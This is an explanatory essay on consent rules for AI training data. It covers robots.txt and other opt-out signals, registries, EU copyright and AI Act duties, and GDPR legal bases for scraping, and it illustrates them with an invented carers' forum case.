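# Consent rules for AI training data and their effects on model behaviour

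## What consent to AI training means

Consent to AI training is permission to use something a person made, said or revealed as material for building an AI model. Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from trillions of words of web pages, books, computer code and conversation, and from human ratings of their answers. Developers never asked most of the people behind this material for permission.

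Consent rules for training data are either opt-out or opt-in. An opt-out rule lets a developer use data unless its owner or subject objects, while an opt-in rule requires their agreement first. Developers usually apply these rules through consent filtering, which removes material from the training corpus (the body of text a model learns from) if its owner or subject has refused or, under an opt-in rule, has not agreed. The effect of a refusal depends heavily on when the developer receives it.

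### From web page to model

Developers start work on a model by collecting data. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) describes how they send out crawlers (programs that fetch web pages automatically), copy ready-made datasets, buy licences and use their own customers' data. The Office warns that "publicly available" does not mean authorised. The Pile, a widely used dataset, included both Wikipedia and Books3, a set of 196,640 books from a pirate file-sharing source. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists Common Crawl (a free archive of web pages), data that Anthropic's own crawler collected from March 2024 to July 2026, licensed and other private datasets, some users' chats, text that other AI models generated, and physical texts that the company acquired.

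Refusal works best before a page is collected. A website owner can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away, and a crawler that obeys won't copy the page. The request doesn't remove older copies in archives or reposts on other sites.

Developers next filter the data. They discard duplicates and junk, remove menus and buttons, and merge sources, often "up-sampling" favourites such as Wikipedia so that they appear more often in training. A late refusal can still take full effect at this point, because no model has yet been trained on the data. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) applied late refusals to the training data for a family of open Swiss models. They took the million English and million non-English domains that contributed the most text and fetched each reachable site's robots.txt as of January 2025. If the file blocked AI crawlers, they removed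 the site's text from every crawl back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens (the word fragments that models process) and 4% of the multilingual ones. They treated a missing robots.txt as permission and kept the site's text.

People who refuse consent can also ask a dataset's publisher to remove their data. *The Moltbook Files* (2026), a collection of posts by AI agents, promises to act on takedown requests within 30 days. Removal affects future downloads but not the copies that others already hold.

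Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, start out random. The training program shows the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next token with the real one, nudges the weights towards a better guess, and repeats this across the whole corpus. Afterwards there is no file to delete, since each post has left its effect in the same billions of numbers as everything else. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, point to the asymmetry: a person can give consent in a moment but cannot take it back in one, short of the developer retraining the model. (Researchers are working on cheaper ways of removing data from weights, with difficulty.)

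A refusal that comes after pretraining mostly affects only later models. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes its opt-out mechanism as one for future training. Even a later model can retain the influence of data that has since been refused. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) again applied crawler opt-outs retroactively, but continued training from the Apertus 1.0 weights instead of starting afresh. A site that began blocking crawlers in mid-2025 could keep its pages out of the new training text, but any effect those pages had already had on the old weights carried over.

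In post-training, developers use a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples and ratings to shape how the model treats users. Anthropic (2026) says it aims for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to behave in line with a written statement of values, which it calls a constitution. At this stage, users and raters are the people who can refuse consent. Anthropic says it may use chats for training only if the user has allowed it or has sent feedback, which includes pressing a thumbs button.

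A company that runs a model on its own servers can still filter the output, which hides information without changing the weights. It loses that control if it publishes the weights, because anyone can then copy them and train them further, as Perplexity and Nvidia did with Meta's Llama 3. Many chatbots also look up web pages while they answer, so an article that its author kept out of training may still appear in an answer.

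### Whose consent

The word "consent" covers three claims, and they belong to different people.

Copyright gives an author or publisher a claim to control a work, and consent takes the form of a licence that the rightholder can sell. EU law lets developers mine text that they can lawfully access unless the rightholder has reserved that use in machine-readable form. In practice, someone other than the rightholder often sets this signal. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025), a study of image datasets, distinguishes the data owner from the data host, who controls the address where the image is stored. Because ownership is hard to trace online, the study treats whoever placed an image on a page as its owner. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, crawled 3.4 million websites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany, and found that the default settings of web platforms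 and hosting companies accounted for 15% to 78% of opt-outs, depending on the country. Lawenda calls this "delegated consent", though the term overstates the site owner's role if they never saw the setting.

People also have a claim to control information about themselves, even when someone else wrote it down. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the person can withdraw it at any time. Consent is only one of the regulation's lawful bases for processing personal data, so a developer may be able to use personal data without it.

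Research participants' claim to be asked for consent comes from medicine. After the Second World War, the Nuremberg Code made consent a condition of experiments on people, and ethicists later agreed that it is valid when the participant has adequate information, chooses freely and has the capacity to decide. Participants consent to a described study. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026) notes that research subjects traditionally consent when their data is collected, and that general-purpose models built on brain data strain this arrangement.

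Platforms tend to treat a click on their terms of service as consent. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) reports that American courts mostly treat privacy notices as valid contracts, despite extensive research showing that people do not read them. Reading them might not help much either. One blogger interviewed for *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) knew that her research blogs were probably training data and still had no say in it.

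Different claims can apply to the same post, as an invented case shows. On a forum for carers, a woman writes that her brother, whom she names, stopped taking his lithium in March, and she describes the weeks that followed. She has agreed to let a university team studying the forum analyse her posts. She holds the copyright because she wrote the post. Her brother has a claim over the information because it concerns his health, even though he wrote none of the post and may not know it exists. The study agreement limits what the team may do with its copy.

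If the forum allows AI crawlers, that might settle the copyright question, depending on the terms she accepted. It cannot settle her brother's claim, because he never joined the forum, and her own consent would not settle it either. Her agreement with the university also does not cover a developer who finds the team's dataset online and adds it to a training corpus. If her brother objects successfully, she can still license the post with everything about him removed.

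Refusals are just as imprecise. If the forum blocks AI crawlers, the brother gets what he wants by accident, but every member who would have gladly contributed is excluded too. If the forum doesn't block them, he has few ways to refuse, because robots.txt rules apply to pages, not people. Automatic privacy filters may not help him either. Hernández-Cano and colleagues searched their corpus for email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers and replaced them with markers, but a name next to a diagnosis matches none of those patterns.

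### What a refusal can take away

The carers' thread can contain examples of good behaviour as well as facts about lithium. Suppose another member answers the sister kindly, admits the gaps in their own knowledge, and tells her to ring the clinic today. That reply is also an example of how to treat a frightened person, which makes it alignment-relevant data, meaning text and feedback that shape how a model behaves and which values it expresses, beyond what it knows. The obvious kind is preference data, which consists of human judgements of which model answer is better, but pretraining text can also shape behaviour. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) gave extra weight to positive text about AI in a pretraining corpus, then tested whether filtering out other discussion of AI helped as well. The filtering brought marginal gains, which largely disappeared after post-training. In that setting, at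 least, adding good examples seems to matter more than removing bad ones.

The quality of such data has four sides that a developer can measure.

Accuracy is the share of statements or labels that a competent checker finds correct. The U.S. Copyright Office gives the example of an angry dog mislabelled as a wolf. The equivalent error in preference data occurs when a rater rewards a confident wrong answer.

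Coverage of groups and views means how closely each group's share of the corpus matches its share of the people the model is meant to serve. Gaps in coverage are hard for outsiders to detect and slow to fix. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could misuse alignment techniques, points out that a model cannot produce information absent from pretraining unless later instruction or added context supplies it.

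Examples of wanted conduct are passages in which someone does what the developer hopes the model will do, such as admitting ignorance. To count them, a developer needs a written standard, such as Anthropic's constitution or the Apertus team's published charter. Developers publish measurements of the finished model more often than these counts. Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 1,350 pairs of requests that asked for the same thing from opposite political sides, and another Claude model graded the answers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 97.9% for even-handedness, compared with 86.2% for Claude Sonnet 5. Such scores don't show which data produced the change.

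Known origin is the share of the corpus for which the developer can name the source, how it was obtained and on what terms. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) breaks this into items that an outsider can check, including the largest public datasets, the crawler's name and the opt-out protocol it follows. Developers do poorly on these items. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the official template asks for the domains they crawled. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no developer had named the specific websites. The brother in the example could not find out from any of these summaries whether a developer had crawled the forum.

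A small project can trace its training data in detail. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a Tamil language model, reports that an audit of the post-training data found 37 lines the developers had rewritten with Claude, an exception to their own rule about generated text. It also discloses that the developers asked two companies for permission to train on the output of the companies' text-recognition tools, and that neither had granted it by late October 2026. Developers need to know where a text came from to honour a refusal of permission to use it, though knowing its origin does not give them that permission.

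### How refusal shifts a corpus

Consent filtering can improve known origin and damage coverage in one step. The size of the damage follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose a group supplies a share s of a corpus and permits use at rate a, while everyone else permits use at rate b. Filtering keeps s·a of the corpus from the group and (1 − s)·b from everyone else, so the group's new share is

s·a / (s·a + (1 − s)·b)

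If both the group and everyone else supply something, this equals s only if a = b. In an invented corpus of 1,000 posts about a medicine, patients wrote 200 and clinicians, companies and journalists wrote the rest.

| Writers | Posts before | Permission rate | Posts kept | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 200 | 30% | 60 | 20% | 7.7% |
| Everyone else | 800 | 90% | 720 | 80% | 92.3% |

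The corpus loses 22% of its posts, and the patients' share of it falls by well over half. If both groups had permitted use at a rate of 30%, the corpus would have shrunk by 70%, but patients would still have made up a fifth of it. The change in the patients' share depends on the ratio of the two groups' permission rates, a and b, so the total loss is a poor guide to it.

The size of the shift also depends on how one groups the documents. Losing 8% of English text and 4% of text in other languages, as Apertus did, would take a corpus from 60% English to 59%. Grouping by type of website would probably show a larger shift. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) audited 14,000 web domains behind three open corpora and found that news sites, forums and social media accounted for most of the restrictions.

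Neither a nor b measures only what people want. A group that mostly stays silent has a high permission rate under an opt-out rule and a low one under an opt-in rule, even if its opinions are the same. Platform defaults also affect how many sites opt out. Lawenda found that 60% to 95% of a platform's sites carry the opt-out when the platform switches it on by default, but at most 2.1% do when owners must switch it on themselves. Differences in views between the platforms' customers are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

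A developer could restore the patients' share to 20% by up-sampling, which here means counting each of the 60 surviving posts three times to give 180 against 720. The extra copies would still come only from patients who consented. If those patients differ from the ones who refused, a problem called consent bias, the repetition amplifies the difference. It also raises the risk of memorisation, a model's ability to reproduce its training text nearly word for word. The U.S. Copyright Office lists duplicates and repeated training on the same example among the causes of memorisation. The patients who agreed would then be the most likely to have their posts reproduced by the model.

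## Opt-out signals and registries

On the web, a refusal usually applies to an address, whereas the patients' example assumes that each post carries its own consent or refusal. Whoever controls the address writes the refusal, and a developer sees it only by checking there. Other mechanisms put the refusal inside the file or on a central list, which solves some of these problems but creates others.

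### Reading a robots.txt file

A site owner places robots.txt at the top level of the site and divides it into groups of rules. Each group starts with a name, normally that of a crawler, followed by the paths it may or may not fetch. A forum that wants to stay in search results but out of training might publish this file:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /

User-agent: __usage_ai-training
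Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

The first line names GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler for training text. The second is a request that it fetch nothing, since the slash stands for every path on the site. The next two lines allow OAI-SearchBot, which OpenAI runs for search in ChatGPT. AI観測ラボ's *robots.txtで「AI学習に使わないで」と伝えられる？* (2026), a Japanese guide for site owners, gives this pairing as a way to approximate "search yes, training no".

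The last group names a purpose instead of a crawler. Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, proposed this signal on 30 October 2026. Kelley explains in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* that any developer that supports the name reads the rules beneath it as a preference about training. Here the forum refuses training on everything except its press kit. Both rules match a press-kit page, and the one with the longer path takes precedence. GPTBot still can't fetch the press kit, because its own group blocks it from the whole site. OpenAI confirms in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* that the new signal will not replace the company's existing crawler controls.

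Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have all backed the shared name for opting out of AI training in robots.txt. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) reports that none of them had said by the end of October that it was reading the name. Microsoft will start on 1 February 2027, and Google plans to start early that year. Old robots.txt files won't count as a refusal under the shared name. Many site owners use a group headed with an asterisk to address every crawler they haven't named, but Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, points out that such a group never matches the new name.

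Until then, owners have to list crawlers one by one, and each new crawler is free to collect data until the owner adds it to the file. The asterisk would apply to new crawlers, but it would also apply to any search engine the owner forgot to exempt.

Naming crawlers also fails when one crawler serves two purposes. *Google's Illyes* (Southern, 2026) reports Google's position that robots.txt covers crawling, not the later use of the content. Google's workaround is Google-Extended, a name that site owners put in robots.txt to control how Google uses pages it has collected. According to *Explaining Google-Extended* (Rijo, 2026), owners can use it to refuse the use of their pages for training Gemini models and for "grounding", which means looking up pages to base an answer on, in the Gemini app and Google's Vertex AI service. It does not keep a site out of AI Overviews or AI Mode, the generated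 answers in Google Search.

Google will treat the shared name as a Google-Extended block, so a site that refuses training will also drop out of Gemini answers that cite web pages. But in *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls*, Schwartz (2026) reports that Microsoft is separating the choice about training from the choice about AI answers, while keeping the pages eligible for ordinary Bing results. The same two lines will therefore block different uses at different companies. In *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, Cooper (2026) criticises the proposal for having no matching name for search, which would have let owners declare "search: yes; AI training: no".

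Kelley's draft has no official standing at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet. The IETF's AI Preferences group has spent nearly two years on a fuller system. One of its drafts defines categories of use that a site can allow or disallow. Another defines how a site attaches its choice to a page, for example with the line `Content-Usage: train-ai=n`, as reproduced in the directory Data Licenses. A site can put that line in robots.txt or in the header sent with each page. The line is new, however, and Google's software discards robots.txt lines it does not recognise. Kelley's draft avoids this problem by using only existing vocabulary.

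The IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page listed August 2026 as the target for both drafts, but the group missed it. Cooper reports that members have nearly settled what "AI training" means and provisionally agreed on "search", but still disagree about the use of pages when a model answers. According to notes from an IETF meeting, the group is not building any technical enforcement.

Publishers have backed Really Simple Licensing (RSL), which links robots.txt to a file of licence terms so that a site can either refuse use of its content or set a price for it. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* calls the overall result fragmented.

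### Why copies escape

Suppose the carers' forum publishes the file above, and a reader pastes the sister's post into a blog. A crawler visiting the blog checks that site's robots.txt, which contains no rule about the forum. The crawler can obey every instruction it finds and still collect the post. The sister can't prevent this because she controls neither site. Even on the forum, the refusal comes from the site rather than from her. IETF's *AI Preference Vocabulary* (2026) notes that a preference in robots.txt implies only that it came from a server.

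An opt-out tag inside a file can stay with it when it is copied. IPTC, a standards body for the news media, and the PLUS Coalition created a "Data Mining" field for photographs. Its settings include a ban on AI training and a ban on all mining except search indexing. C2PA, a standard for signed records of a file's origin, can carry a similar refusal. The TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep), from a community group at the web standards body W3C, works both on websites and inside files such as e-books. It lets owners state whether they reserve text and data mining rights and link to their policy.

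Platforms and editing programs often strip opt-out tags from files. Older copies never had them, and a pasted forum post has no file to tag. Bitkom's *TDM opt-out solutions* (2026), a position paper from the German digital industry association, notes that a C2PA signature proves who signed a file but not whether the signer owns the rights. Tags on web pages work only as long as companies keep honouring them. Microsoft has treated the page tags NoArchive and NoCache as AI opt-outs, but it will stop doing so on 1 March 2027, and owners who don't switch to another signal will lose their opt-out.

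Registries record opt-outs in a list that developers can check. Spawning runs a Do Not Train registry where people can enter individual works. According to Bitkom, the registry doesn't verify who owns a work, so anyone could register someone else's. Bitkom also complains of downtime, slow item-by-item lookups, and a process that makes people search limited image collections by hand or install a browser extension. Although Bitkom's members include companies that would have to consult such a registry, the lack of ownership checks is a real problem.

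BigCode, an open research project led by Hugging Face and ServiceNow, avoided most of that problem by limiting its opt-out to one dataset, a collection of openly licensed source code called The Stack. Programmers could enter a GitHub username in a search tool, see which of their repositories the dataset contained, and request removal through their GitHub account. BigCode left those repositories out of later versions and told users of the dataset to move to the newest one. The GitHub account served as rough proof of identity, though a repository may contain code by many people. The opt-out did not cover other datasets that held the same code.

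A registry could also identify works by their content. Wolters Kluwer's *TDM registry* describes how to do this with the International Standard Content Code (ISCC), a fingerprint that software computes from a file's content. The rightsholder computes the code and records a refusal under it. A developer computes codes for the files it has collected and drops those that match. Renaming a file or stripping its tags doesn't affect the match, and the fingerprint tolerates compression, cropping and small edits. The rightsholder can withdraw the refusal later by updating one record.

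Preiss (2026), in *EU study backs copyright registry pilot for AI training opt-outs*, reports that a July 2026 European Commission study found such a registry technically feasible for the EU. The study proposed a pilot with a central search tool linked to the industry or national bodies that handle registrations. As groundwork, the EU Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO) identified the existing opt-out tools in its 2025 study of generative AI and copyright, and in May 2026 it published a map of the databases and metadata standards that describe copyright works. Wolters Kluwer's *The EUIPO's Metadata Mapping Study* summarises the map.

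Fingerprints can miss copied text. If the sister's post were pasted into the middle of a long blog entry, the software would probably find no match, because it computes the code for the whole entry. Fingerprints can also produce false matches. Bitkom calls ISCC prone to collisions, where different works produce similar codes. One false match per thousand files would wrongly remove a million files from a collection of a billion. The registry also would not decide who owns a work, according to Out-Law News' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study*.

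### What EU law adds

In most places these signals are requests. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive gives them legal weight. It creates a copyright exception for text and data mining (TDM), the automated analysis of large amounts of material, that applies only if the rightsholder has not expressly reserved that use "in an appropriate manner", such as by machine-readable means for online content. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) explains that once a rightsholder has reserved the use, a developer needs their authorisation. A separate exception in Article 3, for scientific research by universities and similar bodies, has no opt-out.

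Article 4 doesn't name a format for opt-outs, so the law leaves open which signals a developer must look for. The EU's Court of Justice has not yet decided how the article applies to training, and *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) treats the training questions in the pending case as hypothetical.

The EU's AI Act adds a duty for every company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market: it must have a policy for identifying and complying with these reservations. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. Its copyright chapter commits signatories to five things:

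- keeping and applying a copyright policy
- crawling only content they can lawfully access, which rules out bypassing paywalls
- identifying and obeying rights reservations when they crawl
- reducing the risk that their models produce infringing output
- giving rightsholders a contact point and a way to complain

To honour reservations, signatories must use crawlers that respect robots.txt and any later version that the IETF shows to be workable for both sides. They must also obey other suitable machine-readable protocols that a standards body has adopted or an EU-level process has identified. Companies that don't sign still have the duty under the Act, and the Commission's AI Office supervises them too.

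That EU-level process is supposed to produce a list of accepted protocols, which the Commission will review at least every two years, according to SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights*. The Commission consulted on the list from December 2025 to January 2026. *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We?*, by the picture agency association CEPIC, reports that the consultation covered seven protocols and exposed strong disagreement. A workshop on 2 June didn't resolve the disagreement, and the Commission postponed the second workshop, according to de Champris (2026) in *Copyright & AI*. In its July reply to Parliament, the Commission described the process as still under way. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (19 October 2026) still lists "No agreed standard" among the problems. So the list had apparently not come out by then, and robots.txt remained the only protocol that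 the Code names.

The table compares the mechanisms. "Legal force" means force in the EU.

| Mechanism | Who can refuse | Unit | Separates training from search? | Reaches data already collected? | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt by crawler name | Site owner | Site or path | Only if the company uses separate names | Only if the developer checks again | Possible Article 4 reservation; Code signatories must obey |
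| Shared training name (from 2027) | Site owner | Site or path | Yes, but Google also stops Gemini grounding | Only if the developer checks again | Voluntary support; possible Article 4 reservation |
| TDMRep | Site owner or publisher | Site, path or file | No | Files that already carry the tag | Designed for Article 4; not on an agreed list |
| IPTC photo field | Whoever edits the file | One copy | Yes | Files that already carry the tag | Possible Article 4 reservation; not on an agreed list |
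| Do Not Train registry | Anyone who registers | Listed work | Yes, covers training only | Yes, if the developer checks its files | Same as the photo field |
| The Stack's opt-out | GitHub account holder | Repository | Yes, covers the dataset only | Yes, in later versions | BigCode's own policy |
| Fingerprint registry (proposed) | Rightsholder | Work and its close copies | Undecided | Yes, if the developer checks its files | Would express an Article 4 reservation |

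Developers can recheck robots.txt for pages they crawled earlier, as the Apertus team did, but few of these opt-out mechanisms prompt them to do so. Registries make rechecking routine, but only for future training runs.

### Who should bear the cost

Technology companies object that more protocols would raise costs and create more contradictions. De Champris, writing on a technology trade association's blog, argues that forcing developers to read TDMRep and similar tags would fragment the web and raise compliance costs, and that the Commission should leave the matter to bodies such as the IETF. Bitkom criticises all seven protocols. It puts TDMRep's uptake below 3% and counts fewer than 50 images with a signed C2PA refusal.

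Low uptake is weak evidence against a signal, since owners have little reason to publish one that no crawler reads. The present arrangement is also fragmented, and the burden falls on site owners, who OpenAI itself says have had to keep separate rules for every provider. Waiting for the IETF also means accepting that a robots.txt rule doesn't stay with a work when it is copied elsewhere. That is why CEPIC has asked the AI Office to recognise IPTC tags, which picture agencies already use. The industry has a good argument against a duty to read seven overlapping formats, but that argument is much weaker against a short list with one signal for sites and one for works.

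Rightsholders' more basic objection is that opt-out makes people work to stop a use they never agreed to. Out-Law News reports that respondents to a British government consultation on a similar rule warned of a heavy burden on individuals and small businesses. They also warned that opting out across many platforms and copies would be impossible at scale. The government shelved the plan so that it could gather more evidence.

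Biga (2026) argues for opt-out in *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief that Meta funded. According to Biga, opt-in would require a licence for every piece of content, while opt-out spares developers that cost and still lets owners refuse. Biga adds that copyright continues to apply to what a model generates, but concedes that easier access for developers means smaller direct benefits for owners, and that opt-out works only with standardised, machine-readable reservations. The EU has not yet agreed on these.

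Opt-outs bring developers real savings and give a newspaper with technical staff real control. But someone like the sister on the forum, who has no site of her own and may never have heard of robots.txt, is treated as having given permission if she does nothing. A fingerprint registry would make her task easier, since one record could cover many copies, but she would still have to know about it and act first. STM, a trade association for academic publishers, warns in *EU Commission publishes feasibility study on TDM right reservation registry* that a registry would be expensive to build and maintain and would leave open how far AI companies comply.

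## Data protection law and the legal basis for training

Opt-out signals and registries are for people who own a work or run a website. The brother in the carers' forum example does neither, so copyright gives him no say over the thread about his illness. He does have a say under data protection law, because the thread contains his personal data, which the GDPR defines as information about an identified or identifiable person. A developer that collects the thread needs a lawful basis for using it, even if the forum's owner allows crawlers.

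### Why scrapers seldom rely on consent

Article 6 of the GDPR lists six lawful bases for processing personal data: the person's consent, a contract with them, a legal obligation, the protection of someone's life, a public task, and legitimate interest. A company that scrapes the web to train a chatbot can use only consent or legitimate interest. It has no contract with most of the people on the pages and no legal obligation to build the chatbot, and it is neither protecting lives nor performing a public task.

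The GDPR's conditions for consent are hard for a company to meet when it scrapes training data from the web. Consent must be specific, and agreeing to post on a forum doesn't cover AI training. It must also be informed and freely given, so people must know beforehand who wants their data and why, and be able to refuse without suffering for it. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. A company that collects billions of pages doesn't know who most of the people on them are or how to reach them. Even if they agreed, they could withdraw the next day, when their data might already have affected the model's weights.

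In *Why Europe’s new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark*, the web scraping company Zyte accepts the regulators' view that a missing robots.txt file does not mean anyone has consented to the scraping of their personal data. The Apertus team treated a missing file as permission. That may be enough for a site owner's opt-out, but it does not establish the consent of the people described on the site.

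A company that relies on legitimate interest does not need people's agreement before it uses their data. Private companies often rely on this basis when they scrape data for AI training, according to *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). The EU's national data protection authorities agree on common guidance through the EDPB. *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), a post on the law blog Privacy World, observes that the guidelines treat legitimate interest as the realistic option and almost entirely dismiss consent.

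### The three-part test applied to a forum

Suppose a company wants to train a general-purpose chatbot, and its crawler reaches a carers' forum. Anyone can read the forum without logging in, and its robots.txt doesn't mention AI. The company can rely on legitimate interest as its legal basis only if it meets three conditions.

The developer must pursue a legitimate interest. A commercial aim can qualify if it is lawful and definite. "A chatbot that can answer carers' questions" would probably qualify, but "data that may prove useful one day" would not.

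The company must also need the personal data for that aim. It can argue that a model learns how carers talk from real conversations between carers. It would struggle to show that it needs the brother's name, since the model learns just as much from the sister's account with the name replaced. It would have the same difficulty with members' profiles and locations. The necessity requirement may therefore limit what the company keeps without stopping the project.

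Finally, the company must weigh its interest against the interests and rights of the people concerned. The value of the product and the help it might give future carers count in the company's favour. However, the brother has no relationship with the company and wouldn't expect it to hold his medical history. If the model memorised the thread and reproduced it for an employer, he could lose a job.

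Safeguards can change the result. The law firm summary Revera's *EDPB Opens Public Consultation on Web Scraping Guidelines for Generative AI* lists several from the guidelines:

- skipping risky sources and pages behind a login
- setting time limits
- telling the public which sites it has scraped, and keeping that information current
- letting people object, or sign up to a registry of refusals
- erasing personal data quickly, or making it anonymous
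- taking steps against memorisation

A company that adopts no safeguards can't rely on legitimate interest. Revera cites the guidelines' example of a voice-cloning tool trained without any. A company also can't write one assessment for the entire web. *Thought for the week*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, stresses that the EDPB wants a documented assessment for each case.

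If the company replaced names, published its list of sources and tested for memorisation, it might meet the legal test for using threads about benefit forms or respite care. Using the lithium thread would be harder to justify, because health data needs more than a lawful basis.

### The right to object

Under Article 21 of the GDPR, a person can object when a company uses their data on the basis of legitimate interest. They must give grounds relating to their particular situation. The company then has to stop, unless it needs the data for a legal claim or shows compelling grounds that override the person's interests. Only objections to direct marketing are unconditional.

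The brother has good grounds because his sister disclosed his illness without asking him, and people who know him could recognise him. A forum member who simply dislikes AI companies has a weaker case, since that dislike has little to do with their particular situation.

People who want to object to the use of their scraped data first have to find out which company to contact. The GDPR normally requires a company to tell people that it has collected their data, but the EDPB accepts that a scraper might not have to inform them individually if doing so is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The only notice may be on the website of a company they have never dealt with. The company then has to find their data, and a search for a person's name will return posts about others with the same name and miss posts that refer to the person only as "my brother". To object effectively, people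 may have to send the company the address of the thread they want it to stop using.

An objection made after training is harder to act on because the person's data may already have influenced the model's weights. The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 on AI models suggested two safeguards, which Mondaq's *EDPB opinion on AI models and data protection compliance* summarises: waiting a reasonable time between collecting data and using it, and giving people an unconditional opt-out. Both go further than Article 21 requires. The EDPB offered them as ways to help a company meet the legitimate interests balancing test, so a company can choose other safeguards instead.

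### What the scraping guidelines ask of developers

The EDPB adopted Guidelines 03/2026 on 7 July 2026 as a draft for public consultation. They cover private companies that scrape other people's websites to train generative AI. Sidley's *What Do the European Data Protection Board’s Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026) notes that they also apply to companies that acquire datasets someone else has scraped, so downloading a ready-made corpus doesn't exempt a developer. The guidelines don't cover a company's use of its own customers' data.

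Much of the advice from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) concerns data minimisation, the rule that a company should collect only the data its purpose requires. Before crawling, a developer should define precise collection criteria, consider using synthetic data, and filter out certain categories of information. The EDPB also suggests excluding sites that structurally contain certain types of data and sites that clearly oppose scraping. After collection, the developer can filter for fixed patterns, replace real data with synthetic data, or anonymise what is left. Pattern filters would still miss a post that mentions a brother's diagnosis, so the choice of sources does more to protect him.

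A carers' forum is an obvious candidate for exclusion because its members discuss illness. Excluding it would protect the brother without any action from him, but would also remove the kind reply to his sister and thousands of others like it. In the earlier arithmetic, exclusion sets the forum's permission rate to zero. A developer that follows the advice closely could have plenty of text about illness by clinicians and journalists, but little by people who live with it.

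In copyright law, robots.txt can reserve the owner's rights. The EDPB's advice on sites that oppose scraping also makes the file a reason to collect less personal data, whoever wrote the text. Zyte objects that this treats a platform's setting as if it showed each person's wishes, and that some people post because they want an audience. Zyte sells scraping services, but its description is fair, and it fits Lawenda's finding that platform defaults account for many opt-outs. Still, wrongly including a post may expose somebody's illness, while wrongly excluding one does its author little harm. A cautious default therefore makes sense for the people concerned, although it leaves less text in the corpus.

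For accuracy, the EDPB recommends reliable sources, a timestamp on the data, and validation before training. The timestamp matters because a sentence in the thread such as "He stopped taking his lithium in March" could be true in April and false by June, and a model trained on the sentence without its date may present it as current.

Most of these measures are recommendations, so a developer that ignores one doesn't automatically break the law. But ignoring one weakens the developer's position in the balancing test, which the authorities that wrote the guidelines also enforce. Privacy World criticises the draft for imposing duties despite the difficulties that the EDPB admits. The EDPB took comments until 30 October 2026, and the consultation draft, version 1.0, still appears to be the only version.

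### Health data collected by accident

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of special categories of personal data, which include health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, unless a listed exception applies. Legitimate interest isn't one of the exceptions. Explicit consent is, but a scraper doesn't have it. Another exception covers data that the person has manifestly made public. If a woman writes openly about her own depression and her brother's health, this exception might apply to her data, but it can't apply to his, because he published nothing.

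Read strictly, the prohibition on processing sensitive data would make almost any large crawl of the web unlawful, since some page will mention somebody's illness. The EDPB looks to *GC and Others*, a 2019 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice about Google's search engine, for a way to avoid this result. People had asked Google to remove links to pages that contained sensitive information about them. The court held that the prohibition applies to a search engine operator, but only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice, Google had to examine a link when someone complained about it, but did not have to vet the whole web beforehand.

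The EDPB considers that this reasoning can extend to a developer that picks up special category data incidentally in a wider crawl, provided the developer takes measures to prevent the data from being collected and spread. According to Malcolm Dowden of the law firm Pinsent Masons, the activity must resemble a search engine's in relevant ways, the developer must not have collected the data intentionally, and it must be difficult or impossible to assess the extent to which the crawl involves such data.

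Under those conditions, the same post can be lawful to collect in one place and unlawful in another. If a reader pastes the sister's words into a gardening blog, a company that crawls gardening blogs collects them incidentally, but a company that crawls the carers' forum for conversations about illness collects them deliberately.

The comparison with search engines is also weak on removal, where the brother needs it most. If he complains, Google can remove a link so that it no longer appears in searches for his name. A developer can delete the thread from its corpus, but the trained model contains no equivalent link to remove. The comparison works only if suppressing the information in the model's answers is an adequate substitute.

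### The proposed article on AI

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding an article to the GDPR that would cover AI training. The proposed Article 88c, part of a package of amendments to EU digital law called the Digital Omnibus, named legitimate interest as a lawful basis for developing and operating AI.

The EU's data protection authorities gave their joint opinion in February 2026, and accounts of it differ. Agence Europe (2026) reports that they favoured the article if it came with safeguards. The slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* report that they found the article unnecessary, but wanted clearer rules on the balancing test, the right to object and transparency if lawmakers kept it. The authorities probably thought the article was unnecessary but tolerable.

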